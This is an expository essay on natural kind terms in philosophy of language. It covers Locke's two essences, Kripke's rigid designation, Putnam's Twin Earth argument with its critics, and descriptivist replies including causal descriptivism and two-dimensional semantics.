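# Natural kind terms and hidden microstructure: jade, water and Twin Earth

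## Kind words and what a finer theory can do to them

A natural kind term is a word, such as "gold", "water" or "tiger", that purports to name a class of things that belong together in nature. Speakers used most of these words for centuries before anyone knew what the things consist of. They sorted samples by colour, weight, taste and use, and chemists and biologists later found a finer way to sort them. Usually the two ways agree closely enough that nobody has to think about the word. Sometimes, though, chemists find two substances under one name, or one substance under two names. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about what the old word applies to in such cases and what makes the answer right.

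### Gold and fool's gold

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts natural classes, such as all the zinc in the world, with arbitrary ones, such as the class of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Culinary vegetables fall somewhere between, since the grouping serves the purposes of cooks. Sharing a property is not enough to make a class natural. Very little follows from the fact that a thing is white, whereas a chemist who knows that a lump is zinc can predict a great deal about it. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) describes natural kinds as classes that people regard as important for explanation, because some deep-lying mechanism accounts for the way their usual features go together. A natural kind is therefore a class whose members share a nature that explains their usual features. Conventionalists doubt that such classes exist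 independently of the interests of the people who classify, but a word can purport to name a natural kind whether or not it succeeds.

The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "gold" is all the gold there is. People recognise gold by its surface properties, which are its look, feel, behaviour and uses. Its microstructure is its parts and their arrangement at a scale too small to perceive unaided, and gold is made of atoms with 79 protons each. Pyrite, the most common fool's gold, looks much the same but is a compound of iron and sulphur.

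A miner can tell pyrite from gold without any chemistry. Pyrite is harder and more brittle than gold, as Binns points out in *What is Fool's Gold?*, and it crushes to a greenish-black powder, while gold gives a yellow one. This makes fool's gold a weaker example than it looks, because someone who thinks that "gold" applies by virtue of surface properties, including malleability, refuses the word to pyrite as firmly as a chemist does. The phrase "fool's gold", however, applies by appearance. The US Geological Survey's recording *What is Fool's Gold?* lists three minerals under it (pyrite, chalcopyrite and biotite), and nobody needs to ask which of them is the real fool's gold.

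### Locke's two essences

John Locke, in *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), distinguished two things people might mean by the essence of gold. The nominal essence is the idea they use to classify things as gold, namely a yellow body of a certain weight that is malleable, melts, and survives fire. The real essence is the constitution of the body's imperceptible parts, on which all those qualities depend. Locke illustrated the difference with the clock at Strasbourg. A countryman sees the hand move and hears the hour strike, while someone who knows the wheels and springs has a different idea of the same machine.

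Locke argued that names stand for nominal essences. People cannot sort things by what they do not know, just as a blind man cannot sort them by colour. Languages are older than sciences, and the people who made the common names had no theory of parts too small to perceive. Chemists also often failed to find in one parcel of sulphur, antimony or vitriol the qualities they had found in another. Locke reasoned that if names stood for real essences, two samples with the same name could no more differ in their properties than two circles can.

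The chemists' disappointment also counts against Locke, though. They expected samples with the same name to behave alike because they assumed that those samples shared an inner nature, and a follower of Locke has to explain that expectation away.

Locke accepted that his view makes the boundaries of a kind vary from speaker to speaker. A child calls anything yellow and shining gold, while adults add weight, malleability and other qualities to the idea. Suppose a piece of matter has every quality of gold except malleability. It is gold to someone whose idea of gold leaves out malleability, but not to someone whose idea includes it, and Locke recognised no further fact about which of them is right. He added that the case is real, since some gold is as brittle under the hammer as glass. He also conceded that people suppose there is a real essence behind each name and would like the name to stand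 for it. He thought this supposition useless because, if "gold" means whatever has the real essence of gold and nobody knows that essence, nobody can tell which pieces of matter the word covers.

That last argument concerns knowledge that chemists have since supplied. It leaves open whether, before they supplied it, the word already applied to all and only the things with that constitution.

### Words as descriptions

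Descriptivism is the view that a word applies to whatever fits the descriptions its speakers associate with it. In its simple form, each word goes with one description, or with a fixed list of properties, all of which a thing must have. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, the founders of modern logic, treated proper names this way. Immanuel Kant held that a person can know that gold is a yellow metal just by examining the concept of gold. The view is attractive because it explains how people can talk about things they could never point to, and why an identity statement can be informative. From "Hesperus is Phosphorus", people can learn that the star they see in the evening is the one they see in the morning.

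Exceptions cause trouble for defining kind words by typical properties. Putnam observed that a green lemon is still a lemon, a three-legged tiger is still a tiger, and gold is still gold when it is a gas. Frege himself had noticed that two people may attach different descriptions to "Aristotle" and still talk about the same man.

The cluster form relaxes the demand. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that by "Moses" a person may understand the man who did a good deal of what the Bible relates, without having decided how much, and John Searle developed the idea for names in general. Saul Kripke, who attacked both forms in lectures of January 1970 published as *Naming and Necessity*, described the cluster as a vote in which some properties hold more shares than others. For a kind word the idea comes to this. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be the properties that speakers associate with "gold", and give each a weight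 w. Count φᵢ(x) as 1 if a thing x has the property and as 0 if it does not. Then x is gold when

w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x) ≥ t,

where t is the threshold for "enough". The simple form is the special case in which t equals the sum of all the weights. With a lower threshold, the green lemon loses one vote and passes.

Kripke aimed his counterexamples at the two ends of this scale. Suppose the air over the gold mines produces an optical illusion, and gold is really blue. Newspapers would report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there is no gold. Tigers could likewise turn out to lack every property by which people first identified them. At the other end, suppose explorers find animals that look exactly like tigers but prove on examination to be reptiles. They would conclude that these animals are not tigers. Changing the weights cannot solve the problem, because a member of the kind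 can have none of the weighted properties and a non-member can have all of them.

Putnam tried to define "lemon" as something that "belongs to a natural kind whose normal members have yellow peel, tart taste" and so on. This fails because the lemons in the shops could all be abnormal and normal lemons could be blue, yet those in the shops would still be lemons. He then widened the definition to include kinds whose normal members people once believed to have those features, but this covers too much. If people long ago had known only a few abnormal oranges that looked and tasted like lemons, and had thought them normal, every orange today would count as a lemon. Putnam settled for a dictionary entry that records "natural kind word" and lists yellow peel and tart taste as associated characteristics, without claiming that they define the word.

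### Words as labels on samples

Kripke offered an alternative, which he insisted was only a picture. Someone gives a thing its name in a "baptism", by pointing at it or describing it, and the name then passes along a chain of speakers. A person late in the chain may know that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist but not how he differs from Murray Gell-Mann. That person can still talk about Feynman because the chain leads back to him. Each speaker must intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

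Kripke imagined a baptism in which people name gold as the substance that makes up all, or almost all, of the items in front of them. He granted that the scene is artificial, since different people may have discovered gold at different times.

Locke had told a similar story. One of Adam's children brings home a glittering lump, and Adam notes that it is hard, yellow and very heavy, and calls it "zahab". He then finds that it bends without breaking, and later that it melts. Locke saw no better reason to include one of these properties than another in the idea behind the name, and no end to the list. On Kripke's picture this difficulty disappears, because "zahab" names the kind of stuff the lump is from the first day. Adam learns more about zahab from his experiments without changing what the word applies to.

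Kripke called an expression a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. "The President of the United States in 1970" is not rigid, because it picks out Richard Nixon but would have picked out Hubert Humphrey if he had won the election. "Nixon" is rigid, because nobody else could have been Nixon. Kripke held that "gold" works the same way. If the hills that hold gold had held pyrite instead, or some better counterfeit, they would have contained no gold, whatever the inhabitants called the stuff. So if gold is the element with atomic number 79, it is that element in every possible situation, even though people needed experiments to find this out. For all anyone knew in 1700, gold could have turned out to be a compound, but given that it is an element, there is no possible situation in which it is a compound.

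Rigidity alone does not yield this result. Kripke also assumes microstructural essentialism, the thesis that atomic structure makes a substance the substance it is. Rigidity is, moreover, hard to define for kind terms. "Nixon" picks out a man, but "gold" cannot rigidly pick out its extension, since there might have been more gold than there is. Perhaps it picks out the kind itself. But Wikforss, citing the philosopher Scott Soames, notes in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* that "chair" and "philosopher" would then be rigid too, so rigidity would no longer set natural kind terms apart.

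### Split, merge and re-extension

The words "almost all" in the baptism allow for a little pyrite in the original sample, which people later reject as never having been gold. But the supposition that the sample is a single kind may be more badly wrong. In that case, Kripke wrote, people sometimes declare that there are two kinds of gold and sometimes drop the word. He added that other outcomes are possible and gave no rule for choosing among them.

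A split is the discovery that things under one name have two or more different microstructures, and a merge is the discovery that things under two names have the same microstructure. Re-extension means settling, after either discovery, what the old concept applies to in terms of the finer theory. This has a practical side, since a buyer who has always paid for W must decide whether to accept both of the newly found types.

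| | Split | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse label | one word, W | two words, V and W |
| Fine types beneath | A and B | A alone |
| Possible extensions | W covers A only; B only; both; or nothing | V and W each cover all of A; each keeps one form of A; or one word lapses |

Several of these extensions can be said to agree with past use, because past use includes both the samples speakers called "W" and their beliefs about what W is. Suppose speakers have called samples of both A and B "W", and have also believed that W is one kind of stuff. If the extension covers both A and B, everything they called "W" was W, but their belief in one kind was false. If it covers only A, that belief can be kept, but many of the samples were misnamed. Jade, which proved to be two minerals, is a case of this sort. If speakers had met only A, both extensions would fit every sample they had named. Putnam's Twin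 Earth, an imagined planet where a different liquid is called "water", is a case of this second sort.

The option that W covers nothing is a serious one. If speakers meant W to name a single inner nature and there is none, then strictly W named nothing, and what they said with it had no content. Wikforss quotes Soames's complaint that this is harsh, given how much information people conveyed with such words. She describes an alternative, on which W was never a natural kind term, whatever its speakers intended. What they said then had content, but nobody can tell what sort of word W is until chemists have studied the samples it was applied to.

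A similar choice arises when two supposed kinds turn out to be one. Locke imagined an Englishman bred in Jamaica who sees the water in his basin frozen for the first time and calls it hardened water. He doesn't count ice as a new species, though other English speakers treat ice and water as two. Locke thought neither needed correcting. Kripke was more definite about an invented case in which people believe that some newly found items form a new kind K, because they wrongly credit the items with a feature that rules out a known kind L. On discovering the error, he thought, they would say that K does not exist. But if nobody had identified L beforehand, they might well say that K exists and that they were wrong only about the feature. Whether people go on saying that K exists therefore depends partly on the order in which they found things, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that naming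 a sample settles the question by itself.

For each real case, we therefore need to ask whether microstructure or surface properties determined what the word applied to, or whether past use left its application to the new case open until someone decided, which philosophers call open texture. If microstructure determined it, we would expect speakers to treat some of their earlier verdicts as errors once they learn the chemistry. If surface properties did, we would expect them to go on using the word as before. If the matter was open, two communities with the same history and the same discovery could settle it in opposite ways without either being mistaken.

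## Twin Earth: two liquids called "water"

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) based an argument on speakers who have met only one of two look-alike substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet that matches Earth in almost every detail and whose inhabitants even speak English. But the liquid they call "water" is not H2O. It has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. It fills the lakes and seas and falls as rain, and nobody can tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. In the longer version of the paper, *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), he added that it tastes like water and quenches thirst.

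A spaceship from Earth lands on Twin Earth. The visitors assume at first that "water" means the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they report home that the word "water" there means XYZ. Visitors from Twin Earth to Earth would send back a matching report. So far this poses no puzzle, since the two planets have two words that sound the same.

Putnam then moved the date back to about 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar1 is a typical English speaker on Earth and Oscar2 is his counterpart on Twin Earth. Every belief that Oscar1 has about water, Oscar2 has about the liquid he calls "water", and they may share their feelings and inner monologue too. They can't match molecule for molecule, because a human body is mostly water, but the argument depends only on their minds matching. Putnam held that Oscar1's word still applied to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, as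 in 1950, although their chemists would have needed about fifty years to discover this.

### The argument against two assumptions

Putnam aimed the story at two assumptions that he found throughout the theory of meaning:

(I) Knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state.

(II) The meaning of a word determines its extension, so words with the same meaning have the same extension.

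Putnam used "psychological state" to mean a "narrow" one, which a person could be in even if nothing else existed. Pain is narrow in this sense, but jealousy of a rival is not, because it requires the rival to exist.

1. In 1750, Oscar1 and Oscar2 are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. If (I) is true, they therefore attach the same meaning to "water".
3. If (II) is also true, the word has the same extension for both of them.
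4. But Oscar1's word applies to H2O and not to XYZ, while Oscar2's applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
5. So (I) and (II) are not both true.

This leaves open which assumption to give up. When each of the two Oscars thinks "I have a headache", the word "I" refers to a different man, yet most people would say that it has one meaning. Putnam could have treated "water" the same way and given up (II). Instead he counted the extension as part of the meaning, which keeps (II) and gives up (I). He gives his reason in a footnote to the 1973 paper. If "water" had the same meaning on both planets, and pronunciation on Twin Earth drifted until people there said "quaxel" instead, the change of sound would not change the meaning. "Water" and "quaxel" would then be synonyms for two different liquids, which Putnam found too odd to accept.

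His conclusion is a form of semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. According to the New Statesman (2025), he later extended this view to thoughts, so that Oscar1 thinks about water while Oscar2 thinks about something else.

### Pointing at a glass

A critic will want to deny premise 4, because every English speaker in 1750 would have called XYZ "water", which suggests that their word covered it. Putnam's answer starts with how someone might teach the word. A teacher points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water", presupposing that the glass contains the same liquid as most of the stuff that the community has called "water". Putnam wrote this relation as sameL. If the presupposition is true, a thing is water if and only if it bears sameL to the liquid in the glass. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the teacher does not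 want the definition to stand, and one of a series of "fallback" conditions applies instead.

Whether two samples stand in the sameL relation is a theoretical question. It may take any amount of research to answer, and later research may overturn the answer. On this account, someone who called XYZ "water" in 1750 was using the word in its present sense but was wrong about which liquids are the same. People could point to Lake Michigan as an example of water in both 1750 and 1850, but by 1850 they knew more about what counts as the same liquid as the water in the lake.

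Putnam had some support for this in a second story, about Archimedes. Imagine that modern chemists experiment, while Archimedes watches, on a piece of metal he could not have told from gold. It might separate into two metals when they melt it, or vaporise at a different temperature from gold. Putnam thought that Archimedes would begin to suspect it was not gold, and would agree that it was not once he heard about its structure. This is better evidence than a simple judgment about Twin Earth, because it concerns what speakers would accept as a correction. But it depends on the metal behaving differently from gold in some experiment. If XYZ behaved like water in every experiment, the chemists would have nothing to show Archimedes. Putnam's wording allows for a difference, since he said only that the two liquids are indistinguishable at normal temperatures and pressures.

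### Which world's glass sets the standard

Putnam also asked what the teacher's words imply about situations that never arise. Let W1 be the actual world, where the glass holds H2O. Let W2 be a possible world where the same glass holds XYZ, which is also what people there usually call "water". There are two ways to take the definition. On the first, a thing in any world is water if it is the same liquid as whatever the glass holds in that world. On the second, it is water if it is the same liquid as what the glass holds in the actual world. In symbols, with g(W) for the liquid in the glass in world W:

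(1′) for every W and every x in W, x is water ↔ x bears sameL to g(W)

(2′) for every W and every x in W, x is water ↔ x bears sameL to g(W1)

If H2O and XYZ are different liquids, a lake of XYZ in W2 is water under (1′) but not under (2′), and a puddle of H2O in W2 is water under (2′) but not under (1′). Putnam held that anyone who teaches the word "water" by pointing intends (2′).

On that choice, the relation sameL has to hold between things in different worlds, as "same height" does between a person who is five feet tall in one world and a person who is five feet tall in another. "Water" also becomes a rigid designator, like "gold" in Kripke's account, so once chemists find that water is H2O, no possible world contains water that is anything else. People in W2 who call XYZ "water" therefore mean something different by the word.

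Here too, rigidity alone does not exclude XYZ. (2′) settles which sample is the standard, and sameL determines how another liquid must resemble it to count as water. Someone who thought two liquids are the same when they look, taste and behave alike could accept (2′) and still count the lake of XYZ as water. XYZ is excluded because sameL is read as sameness of composition.

### Both liquids on one planet

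The 1975 paper includes a variant of Twin Earth that gets much less attention. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, Putnam wrote, it would have been correct to say that there were two kinds of "water". Explorers would then have reported that the liquid on Twin Earth was the XYZ kind of water, rather than that it wasn't water. He compared this case with jade. Elsewhere in the paper he treated a stray sample quite differently, and he also allowed that a name might apply to things with no common structure.

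| What the local samples of "water" turn out to be | What the word covers, according to Putnam |
|---|---|
| All H2O | H2O only |
| H2O, apart from a few odd samples | H2O only, and the odd samples never were water |
| H2O and XYZ, both plentiful | Both, as two kinds of water |
| Many liquids alike only on the surface | Anything with enough of the surface properties |

So whether XYZ is water depends on the mix of samples. In an imagined series of Earths, XYZ makes up a larger and larger share of what people call "water". A bucket of XYZ would not be water on the first Earths but would be water on later ones, though its contents are the same throughout. Putnam did not specify the share at which this changes.

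His account of pointing does not supply one either. Suppose 60 per cent of what people call "water" is H2O and 40 per cent is XYZ, and a teacher points at a glass of H2O. This liquid is the same as most of what they call "water", so the presupposition is true and XYZ is not water. But both liquids are plentiful, so there ought to be two kinds. To avoid the conflict, "most" has to mean something closer to the "almost all" in Kripke's baptism of gold.

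One rule yields the first three rows of the table. A thing is water if it bears sameL to at least one normal local sample, where "normal" excludes the strays. The fourth row needs a surface rule, and the two rules disagree about new discoveries. Suppose explorers from an Earth with both liquids find a third look-alike, PQR, on another planet. PQR is water under the surface rule but not under the first rule, because its composition differs from that of both local liquids. Putnam said that local samples might have two hidden structures or so many that structure becomes irrelevant, with almost continuously many cases in between. His examples were diseases. Cases of tuberculosis turned out to share a cause, while cases of some other diseases share only a set of symptoms.

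The variant also extends the conclusion about the Oscars by showing that a speaker's mind and the samples she has encountered do not together determine what her word applies to. A woman on the mixed Earth might live in a valley that has only H2O and never see XYZ. Her mind and her samples could match those of a woman on the ordinary Earth, but her word would still cover XYZ because other members of her community have called it "water" for centuries.

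### Essence for Kripke, interest for Putnam

In 1975 Putnam described his theory and Kripke's as two ways of making the same point. He said that "water" has an unnoticed indexical component, because water is whatever is relevantly similar to the water around here. Indexical words, such as "here" and "now", depend on context. Philosophers have spoken of a "Kripke–Putnam theory" ever since. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, argued that there are two theories, and suggested the word "essence" for Kripke's and "interest" for Putnam's.

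For Kripke, what makes a substance the substance it is has nothing to do with what people care about. Putnam, by contrast, held that x bears sameL to y when both are liquids and agree in their *important* physical properties, and he added that importance is relative to interests. Composition is normally the important property, because it produces the surface properties. But he allowed that someone who is using XYZ as water may call it water, and that if Mars had animals just like tigers but with a silicon-based chemistry, whether they were tigers would depend on the context.

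Hacking's example is aqua regia, a mixture of one part nitric acid to three or four parts hydrochloric acid. Alchemists prized it for centuries because it dissolves gold, which neither acid does alone. A strict essentialist denies that it is a natural kind, since it is a mixture with no exact proportions. By Putnam's test, two flasks of it can hold the same liquid because they share the property that mattered to alchemists.

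Putnam later moved further from Kripke and gave up the claim that water is H2O in every possible world. Hacking points out that this does not undermine the Twin Earth argument, because Twin Earth is a distant planet in the actual universe, not another possible world. However, if interests determine which properties are important, premise 4 now also requires that speakers in 1750 were already interested in composition, or at least intended to defer to it.

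Putnam thought they had, and that people had meant "water" this way long before they knew what it was made of. McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism* cites evidence from the historian G. E. R. Lloyd that is awkward for this view. Aristotle collected the vapour from heated wine. The resulting liquid was colourless, tasteless and slightly alcoholic, and he apparently counted it as water, as he did the liquid from evaporated seawater. Putnam's claim about what people intended is a historical one, so records like this are more relevant to it than the thought experiments he offered, though one Greek author can't settle how English speakers used their word two thousand years later.

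### XYZ as another kind of water

Many people's first reaction to the story is that XYZ is another kind of water. Lecture notes from the University of Washington compare it to heavy water, which people call water even though it contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Mellor (1977) turned this reaction into an objection in *Natural Kinds*. He held that there was water on both planets all along, and that the chemists discovered that not all water has the same microstructure. If he is right, Oscar1's word and Oscar2's word have the same extension, which includes both liquids, so premise 4 is false and (I) and (II) can both stand. Replying that water must have the microstructure of the local samples assumes what Putnam needed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mellor for the general charge that appeals to essences beg the question.

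Hacking complains that Mellor attacked Putnam for promoting essences when Putnam had not done so. Hacking is right about the word "essence", but Mellor's objection does not depend on it. Mellor can still ask why composition should have been the important property in 1750, when people wanted water for drinking, washing and sailing on, and XYZ would have served them equally well.

In a 1976 reply to Putnam, Eddy Zemach argued that a word can be rigid in ordinary language without being a natural kind term. "Water" might pick out H2O-or-XYZ in every possible world, so its rigidity gives no reason to exclude XYZ. Putnam's verdict therefore doesn't follow directly from (2′), but a word that could rigidly cover two liquids need not have done so in 1750. After the spaceship landed, people might agree to call both liquids water, or only one, but neither decision would show what the word had covered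 before.

Defenders of Putnam usually try to explain away the intuition that the two Oscars mean the same thing by "water". Baker (2005), replying to a reader who had this intuition, attributed it to XYZ looking and tasting like water, and argued that physical natural kinds are defined by what they are made of. But that is the thesis in dispute, and a critic like Mellor thinks that looks and taste are good reasons for calling something water.

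Putnam himself became more relaxed about this. In a comment on Jerry Fodor (1982), he wrote that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water". His purpose in translating would determine whether he added a footnote saying that the liquid is XYZ, and whether he treated the two words as differing in meaning. This fits his view of interests and surveys in which many ordinary speakers say that the liquid is water in one sense and not in another. It is hard to reconcile with premise 4, which requires a single answer for 1750, when there was no translator with a purpose.

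### Whether such a liquid could exist

Another objection is that chemistry rules out XYZ. McDowell takes it from the philosopher Erik Curiel, who notes that scientists can use quantum chemistry to calculate water's specific heat, viscosity, refractive index and many other properties from its molecular make-up. If a different substance shared all of those properties, the quantum theory of chemistry would be wrong.

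McDowell uses this against Putnam in particular. Since Putnam came to reject talk of purely metaphysical possibility, he had to mean Twin Earth as something that explorers might really find. For Putnam, composition is important because it explains why different substances behave differently. But if two liquids with different compositions behaved exactly alike, that explanation would fail, and Putnam would lose his reason for saying that XYZ is not water. Like the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, McDowell thinks that whether XYZ is water would depend on whatever theory replaced modern chemistry, and that there may be no fact about what people ought to say. He compares the case to J. L. Austin's example of a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf, where birdwatchers would not know what to say.

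This objection is strong against a liquid that matches water in every measurable respect, but Putnam needed only a liquid that people in 1750 could not distinguish from water with the tests they had. It could differ from water in refractive index or in its behaviour under high pressure, and composition would still explain the differences that later chemists found. Putnam also gave an example that requires no new chemistry. Aluminium and molybdenum trade places and names on Twin Earth, and ordinary speakers cannot tell pans of one from pans of the other. Metallurgists on both planets can, so this example depends on ordinary speakers deferring to experts, whereas in 1750 there were no experts on the composition of water.

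## Descriptivist answers to Twin Earth

Oscar1 and Oscar2 would describe water in the same words, yet Putnam held that their word "water" applied to different liquids. This refutes descriptivism only if a description picks out the same thing no matter who uses it, but many descriptions don't. "The town where I was born", for example, picks out Leeds for one speaker and Lyon for another. Descriptivists can therefore accept Putnam's verdict, which is premise 4 of his argument, if they can find a description of water that similarly picks out different things for different users.

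### Putting the cause into the description

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis gave the name "causal descriptivism" to theories on which the description associated with a term mentions causes. Frederick Kroon and Frank Jackson developed the idea further. For "water", the description might be "the stuff that causes our watery experiences around here", where "watery" is short for the familiar surface properties. Without knowing any chemistry, Oscar1 picks out H2O with this description because his "here" is Earth, and Oscar2 picks out XYZ because his "here" is Twin Earth.

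This answer keeps Putnam's assumption (I), that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. But it has to weaken assumption (II), since the meaning of "water" now determines its extension only together with the speaker's position in the world.

The description still gives the wrong result for counterfactual situations. If XYZ had filled the lakes on Earth, it would have caused people's watery experiences, but Kripke and Putnam denied that it would have been water. Lewis allowed for this by letting the description be rigid. The usual way to make a description rigid is to add the word "actually". "The stuff that actually causes our watery experiences" picks out H2O even when people use it to talk about a world where H2O does not cause those experiences.

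### One word, two intensions

Two-dimensional semantics describes this dependence more generally. An intension is a function that gives what a word applies to in each possible world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Lewis, Jackson and David Chalmers used the framework to isolate a part of meaning that speakers can know without empirical evidence.

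On this view, people can consider a world in two ways. They can suppose it is the world they live in, or they can hold their real surroundings fixed and treat it as a way things might have been. In the table, "Twin Earth" is a possible world rather than a distant planet, and in that world XYZ fills the lakes around the speaker.

| Taken as the actual world | What "water" applies to on Earth | What "water" applies to on Twin Earth |
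|---|---|---|
| Earth | H2O | H2O |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ |

The top right cell means that if Earth is actual, only H2O counts as water on Twin Earth, so the lakes there contain none. Let f(V, W) be what "water" applies to in world W if V is the actual world, and let @ be the world that really is actual. Then

primary intension: V ↦ f(V, V)

secondary intension: W ↦ f(@, W).

The primary intension is the diagonal of the table, which runs from H2O at the top left to XYZ at the bottom right. The secondary intension is the row for the actual world, which for people on Earth is H2O throughout. Jackson calls these the A-intension (for "actual") and the C-intension (for "counterfactual").

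If Earth and Twin Earth are planets in one universe, both Oscars live in the same world, and the table needs refining further. Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, uses "centred worlds", which are worlds with a marked speaker and time. "Water" then picks out H2O in the world centred on Oscar1 and XYZ in the same world centred on Oscar2.

Putnam had in effect described both intensions. His definition (1′) uses the liquid in each world's own glass as the standard and gives the diagonal, while (2′) uses the liquid in the actual glass and gives the top row. He chose (2′), whereas two-dimensionalists keep both. They can therefore also answer his worry about "quaxel", the word that "water" might turn into on Twin Earth. "Water" and "quaxel" are synonyms in one respect, because they have the same primary intension, but not in the other, because their secondary intensions differ.

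The two intensions also explain how "water is H2O" can be necessary even though chemists had to discover it. Its secondary intension is true in every world, but its primary intension is false at Twin Earth, because anyone who found out that XYZ fills the lakes and always has would have to conclude that water is XYZ.

Jackson's main argument for primary intensions concerns communication. In *Why We Need A-Intensions*, Jackson (2004) compares words to the yellow flag that ships once flew to report yellow fever. The flag was useful only because harbourmasters knew it was connected with the disease. People before Lavoisier used "water" to tell each other where to find something, so they must have known some connection between the word and a property. Nobody had heard of H2O, so the property can't have been that of being H2O. Jackson thinks it was that of being the watery stuff of their acquaintance.

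Chalmers doesn't require a description. In his definition, the primary intension of a sentence is true at a world if a speaker who learned that the world was actual could infer the sentence by reasoning alone. The speaker has to learn about the world in terms that leave out "water" and similar words, because otherwise the inference would be trivial. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, use the concept of knowledge as a parallel. Philosophers readily agree that someone whose justified belief is true only by luck doesn't have knowledge, though forty years of attempts have produced no accepted definition of knowledge.

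### Lakes that hold both liquids

In another possible world, H2O and XYZ each make up about half of what fills the lakes and seas. Chalmers and Jackson say that people who discovered they lived in such a world would conclude that there are two sorts of water, as Putnam also concluded about his mixed Earth. The primary intension therefore picks out both liquids in that world. But if Earth is actual, the secondary intension picks out only the H2O there. So the XYZ counts as water if people learn that they live in such a world, but not if they live on Earth and merely imagine one.

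The mixed world also separates descriptions that looked equivalent. Each description below picks out H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

| Description of water | Half H2O, half XYZ | H2O with small pockets of XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| the only watery stuff around here | nothing | nothing |
| any watery stuff around here | both | both |
| the dominant watery stuff around here | nothing | H2O |
| the dominant watery stuff, or any watery stuff if none dominates | both | H2O |

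Chalmers and Jackson were answering a 1999 paper in which Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued that deriving "water is H2O" from physics requires something like the first description. Chalmers and Jackson reject that description because it rules out two sorts of water. They go on to the fourth, expect further cases to defeat it too, and recommend giving up the search for a perfect one. In a later article of his own, Chalmers glosses the primary intension of "water" as the *dominant* clear, drinkable liquid the speaker is acquainted with. He calls such glosses imperfect, and the imperfection matters in the half-and-half world, where this one, taken literally, picks out nothing.

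The fourth description is easy to challenge. Suppose XYZ fills the oceans while H2O fills the rivers, wells and taps. Most of the liquid by volume is then XYZ, although people mostly drink and wash with H2O. Chalmers and Jackson mention a city-dweller who uses "water" for what comes out of taps and a beach-dweller who uses it for what is in the sea. On Earth the two refer to the same liquid, but in the imagined world they would refer to different ones, unless each also intended to use the word as the other did. Even the word "liquid" is risky. Jackson cites an argument that water might have turned out to consist of tiny rigid clumps that slide over one another, in which case it would be no more a liquid than very fine sand is.

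A description can therefore fit every sample anyone has encountered and still not settle whether a term covers two similar substances with different microstructures, because none of those samples tested the clause that would settle it. Adding clauses helps only with cases somebody has already imagined.

Lewis's theory suggests another answer for the mixed world. He held that a term refers to whatever best fits its description, and that if two candidates fit equally well, its reference is indeterminate between them. He gave Newton's word "mass" as an example. If the reference of "water" is indeterminate in this way, "XYZ is water" is true on one acceptable interpretation and false on another, whereas if there are two sorts of water, the sentence is true. Lewis also thought that words tend to refer to classes whose boundaries follow real similarities in nature. This favours H2O alone or XYZ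 alone over the two together, although he allowed that a word could refer to a poorly unified class when there was good reason for it.

### Speakers who know too little or believe the wrong thing

Kripke and Putnam had objected that speakers often know too little to describe what they are talking about. Putnam could not tell a beech from an elm, but his word "beech" still applied to beeches. Speakers may also be mistaken. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had proved it and Gödel had stolen the proof. In that case, those people would still be talking about Gödel when they used his name.

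Causal descriptivists answer that the descriptions speakers associate with a word can include how they came to use it, not just facts about botany or the history of logic. Lewis suggested that part of the description is that beeches are the causal source of the speaker's own uses of "beech tree". On Jackson's similar account of "quark", someone who doesn't know whether the word comes from physics or biology can mean by it whatever it stands for among the people she got it from. They may have borrowed it from others, and so on back to the physicists. If the chain leads instead to the German cheese called quark, she isn't talking about particles.

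Chalmers treats the Gödel story as evidence for his own view. Readers learn the facts of an imagined world and judge, without further research, that Gödel is not the man who proved the theorem. That is a judgment about a primary intension. It shows that "Gödel" does not have the same primary intension as "the man who proved incompleteness", but "Gödel" may still have a primary intension.

Alex Byrne and James Pryor directed the objection at two-dimensionalism. According to Chalmers, they argued that the theory requires each speaker to know in advance some property that only the referent has, and that speakers generally lack such knowledge. Chalmers replies that speakers only need to be able to work out the referent when given enough information. Jackson adds that such abilities often rest on implicit knowledge. For example, logic students can tell which strings of symbols are well formed,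 and what is wrong with the others, before anyone teaches them the rule.

These replies work, but they make the theory less informative. Chalmers counts what a child *ought* to conclude, given ideal reasoning, even when the child could not actually reach that conclusion. If the property that guides a speaker is whatever lies behind her verdicts, nobody can use it to predict her verdict on a new split. Jackson also argued that opponents of conceptual analysis practise it themselves. Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, reject this argument and his claim that conceptual analysis explains how people categorise things. Philosophers who reject descriptivism give verdicts on Twin Earth, but a shared verdict doesn't show that the same property guided everyone to it.

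Descriptivism also wrongly implies, as Kripke pointed out, that speakers can know certain facts without evidence. If "water" meant "the clear liquid that fills the lakes", for example, people could know without looking that water fills lakes. In *Epistemic Two-Dimensionalism and the Epistemic Argument*, Speaks accepts that two-dimensionalists can avoid Kripke's version of this argument because they need not be descriptivists, but he argues that a similar argument still applies to the most promising forms of their view.

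### Whether the causal theory does the work

Critics also suspect that causal descriptivism succeeds by copying causal theories. Whenever a causal theorist finds the right relation between a word and a thing, the descriptivist adds that relation to the description. Lewis readily accepted this: "When causal theories work, causal descriptivism works too." But if "water" applies to H2O because H2O caused people's use of the word, it is unclear what the description adds.

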